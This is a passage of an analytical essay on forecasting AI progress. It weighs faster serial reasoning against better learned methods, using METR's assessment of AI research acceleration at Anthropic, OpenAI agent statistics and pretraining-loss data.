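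METR's original tests set no time limit for the models, so running the same model on a faster chip wouldn't have changed its horizon. Longer horizons therefore show that models can do more, but not whether shortcuts are the reason. If each step fails independently with a small probability e, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of about

N = 0.69 / e steps

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a reasoner can take about 69 steps before its chance of having made an error reaches 50%. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles this horizon to about 138 steps. Merging steps in pairs also doubles the amount of reasoning it can complete, provided the merged steps are as reliable as the originals.

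In July, METR (2026) described another measure, the expenditure horizon, which tracks how a model's results improve as spending on it increases. It uses problems that people have already worked hard to optimise. This measure comes closer to separating the two views. If one model's results keep improving as spending rises, extra computation is useful. If a new model does better at the same cost, either the model has improved or computation has become cheaper.

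### Once a model can solve a problem at all

Some forecasters think speed will hardly affect when AI matches people, because a model that can solve a problem at all will soon solve it faster than a person can. One version of the argument compares a model that writes 100 tokens a second all day with a person who thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day. The model produces 300 times as many tokens per day, so it could use almost 300 times as many on a problem and still finish first.

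A model that has failed at a problem after using hundreds of times as many tokens as a successful person might need even more, but experience with people suggests that it probably lacks something more tokens won't supply. If one person solves a problem in a month and another has failed after 20 years, another 20 years probably won't help the second. But returns to thinking may follow the logarithm of time, in which case going from 20 years to 40 is a small step. A fairer question is whether someone who failed after 100 months could succeed in 10,000, which can't be tested because 10,000 months is more than 800 years.

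In the discussion of Erdil's essay on clock speeds, a commenter made the stronger claim that whenever AI has managed a task at all, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil replied that this follows from how people define success, since nobody says a machine has mastered Go if it needs years for each good move. He pointed out that chess programs on ordinary computers in 1997 were well below Kasparov's level, but could have reached it with far more time per move. People described such programs as weaker, although they were as good as the best player, only slower.

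The commenter doubted this, because people also used extra time well. In correspondence chess, where players can analyse a move for days, strong players stayed competitive with programs much longer than they did in ordinary games. But Erdil was giving the extra time only to the machine.

Erdil accepted a weaker version of the claim, in which the computation needed to match people falls so fast that the slow period is short. In chess, that period lasted about nine years, from 1997, when Deep Blue won on a supercomputer, to 2006, when a personal computer beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. A shortage of speed might therefore delay human-level performance by some years, while a missing method could delay it indefinitely.

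### How much faster thinking would speed up research

Many forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose thinking takes 60% of a research project and experiments take the rest. If the thinking becomes 50 times faster, Amdahl's law makes the whole project about 2.4 times faster:

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/50) ≈ 2.4

Thinking ten times faster makes a project go 2.2 times as fast, and infinitely fast thinking makes it go 2.5 times as fast. Better judgement about which experiments to run can raise this limit. If the project also needed only half as many experiments, it would go 4.7 times as fast.

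Amdahl's law assumes that the project always needs the same mixture of thinking and experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a more general formula from economics:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the overall gain, β is the share of time originally spent on the work that gets faster, and g is how much faster it gets. σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When σ is 0, neither can replace the other and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 it approaches g^β. For the project above, the result depends strongly on σ:

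| How easily thinking replaces experiments (σ) | Overall gain when thinking is 50 times faster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 10.5 times |

Kwa applied the formula to Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding and always needed code and other work in the same proportion, their code output could at most have doubled. Kwa therefore concludes that code can partly replace other work. In his model, each researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive across a wide range of values for σ.

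Anthropic itself says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The extra code may be wordier or less useful. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, as an earlier METR experiment loosely suggests, and speeds up important code less than routine code.

AI research also depends on computers to run experiments. Kwa cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall pace is proportional to

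labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

Researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would then make the company's progress only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. The report's main finding is that Anthropic's models have been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

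Staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal answers very weak evidence. Even if they were right, they wouldn't contradict the lower figure. By Amdahl's law, if half of the research process went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the whole process would go 1.8 times as fast.

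METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This counts against forecasts that simply extend hardware trends. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Running that AI also takes computation, so speed may still have contributed by letting models do more research work.

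The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists alternative analyses that put the acceleration at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and at 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Outsiders can't fully examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

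METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion. Work that takes little time now could still become the bottleneck, as testing did in the software example.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar mixture of fast and slow work. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

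The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent would complete all three only 7% of the time. People would have to step in on most projects, and their availability would limit how fast the work could go.

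OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as a full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that output is proportional to headcount, but the result is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

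Use of agents at OpenAI grew much faster than measured progress. By October, the average researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, which designed the original index, estimates 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, though the two versions of the index aren't strictly comparable, and research done in October may take months to show up in a model.

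The main ideas still came mostly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Anthropic reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. On this evidence, AI has sped up the execution of research more than the choice of which work to skip.

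### What a model knows before it starts reasoning

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly separates learned judgement from longer reasoning. It tracks pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%.

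A chain of thought doesn't lower this loss, so it measures how much a model has learned to do in a single forward pass. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from four minutes to at least three hours. Most of that gain must have come from changes after pretraining, including longer reasoning.

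Epoch AI's data show the same shift. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that Epoch's index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024. This supports the speed view's claim that models needed more serial steps. But GPT-4 could already write long answers, and models used the extra tokens well only after developers trained them to. Reasoning models gained more steps and better habits together, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

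In 2026, the loss began to fall much faster. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The new model was only slightly better at prediction but could prove much more, which is roughly what one would expect if the shortcut view is right.

OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only a small part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

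Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries could conceivably come to pretraining as early as 2027, because researchers have often missed simple insights for years and a model might find them. He acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A computer can check a proof as soon as it is finished, but testing a new training method requires training a model.

### How the forecasts have done so far

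The essay *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, from early 2025, combines parts of both views. It argues that reasoning models could manage only about four dependent steps in a row, while years of human research involve far more. People can manage those steps because each concept they use stands for hundreds or thousands of others. The author expected general human-level AI to take more than ten years, perhaps 15, but admitted that the step counts were guesses. The author also allowed that sequential reasoning might be a single trick and that models might go from four steps to 1,000 within two years.

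Less than two years later, the second possibility looks closer to what happened. Models have proved famous conjectures, and OpenAI's agents complete about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The main forecast could fail at any time before 2035, and nobody can confirm it until then. The essay was right that models would find inventing new concepts harder than following known ones, but wrong to assume that the number of steps would grow gradually.

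Forecasts of the speed-up in AI research were also too low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was about 2, though its range included 1.3.

A forecast based on past computing budgets could also have been too low, because money for chips has been growing faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He notes that more revenue also means more money for computation.

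None of these forecasts tested one view alone, so their errors can't show which view is right. The errors do suggest that forecasters often make the mistake of projecting one factor while holding the other fixed. Each improvement in models has brought in money for more computation, and some of that computation now runs agents that help researchers find better training methods. Forecasters will miss those methods if they count only chips, and may underestimate the computation used to find them if they look only at methods.
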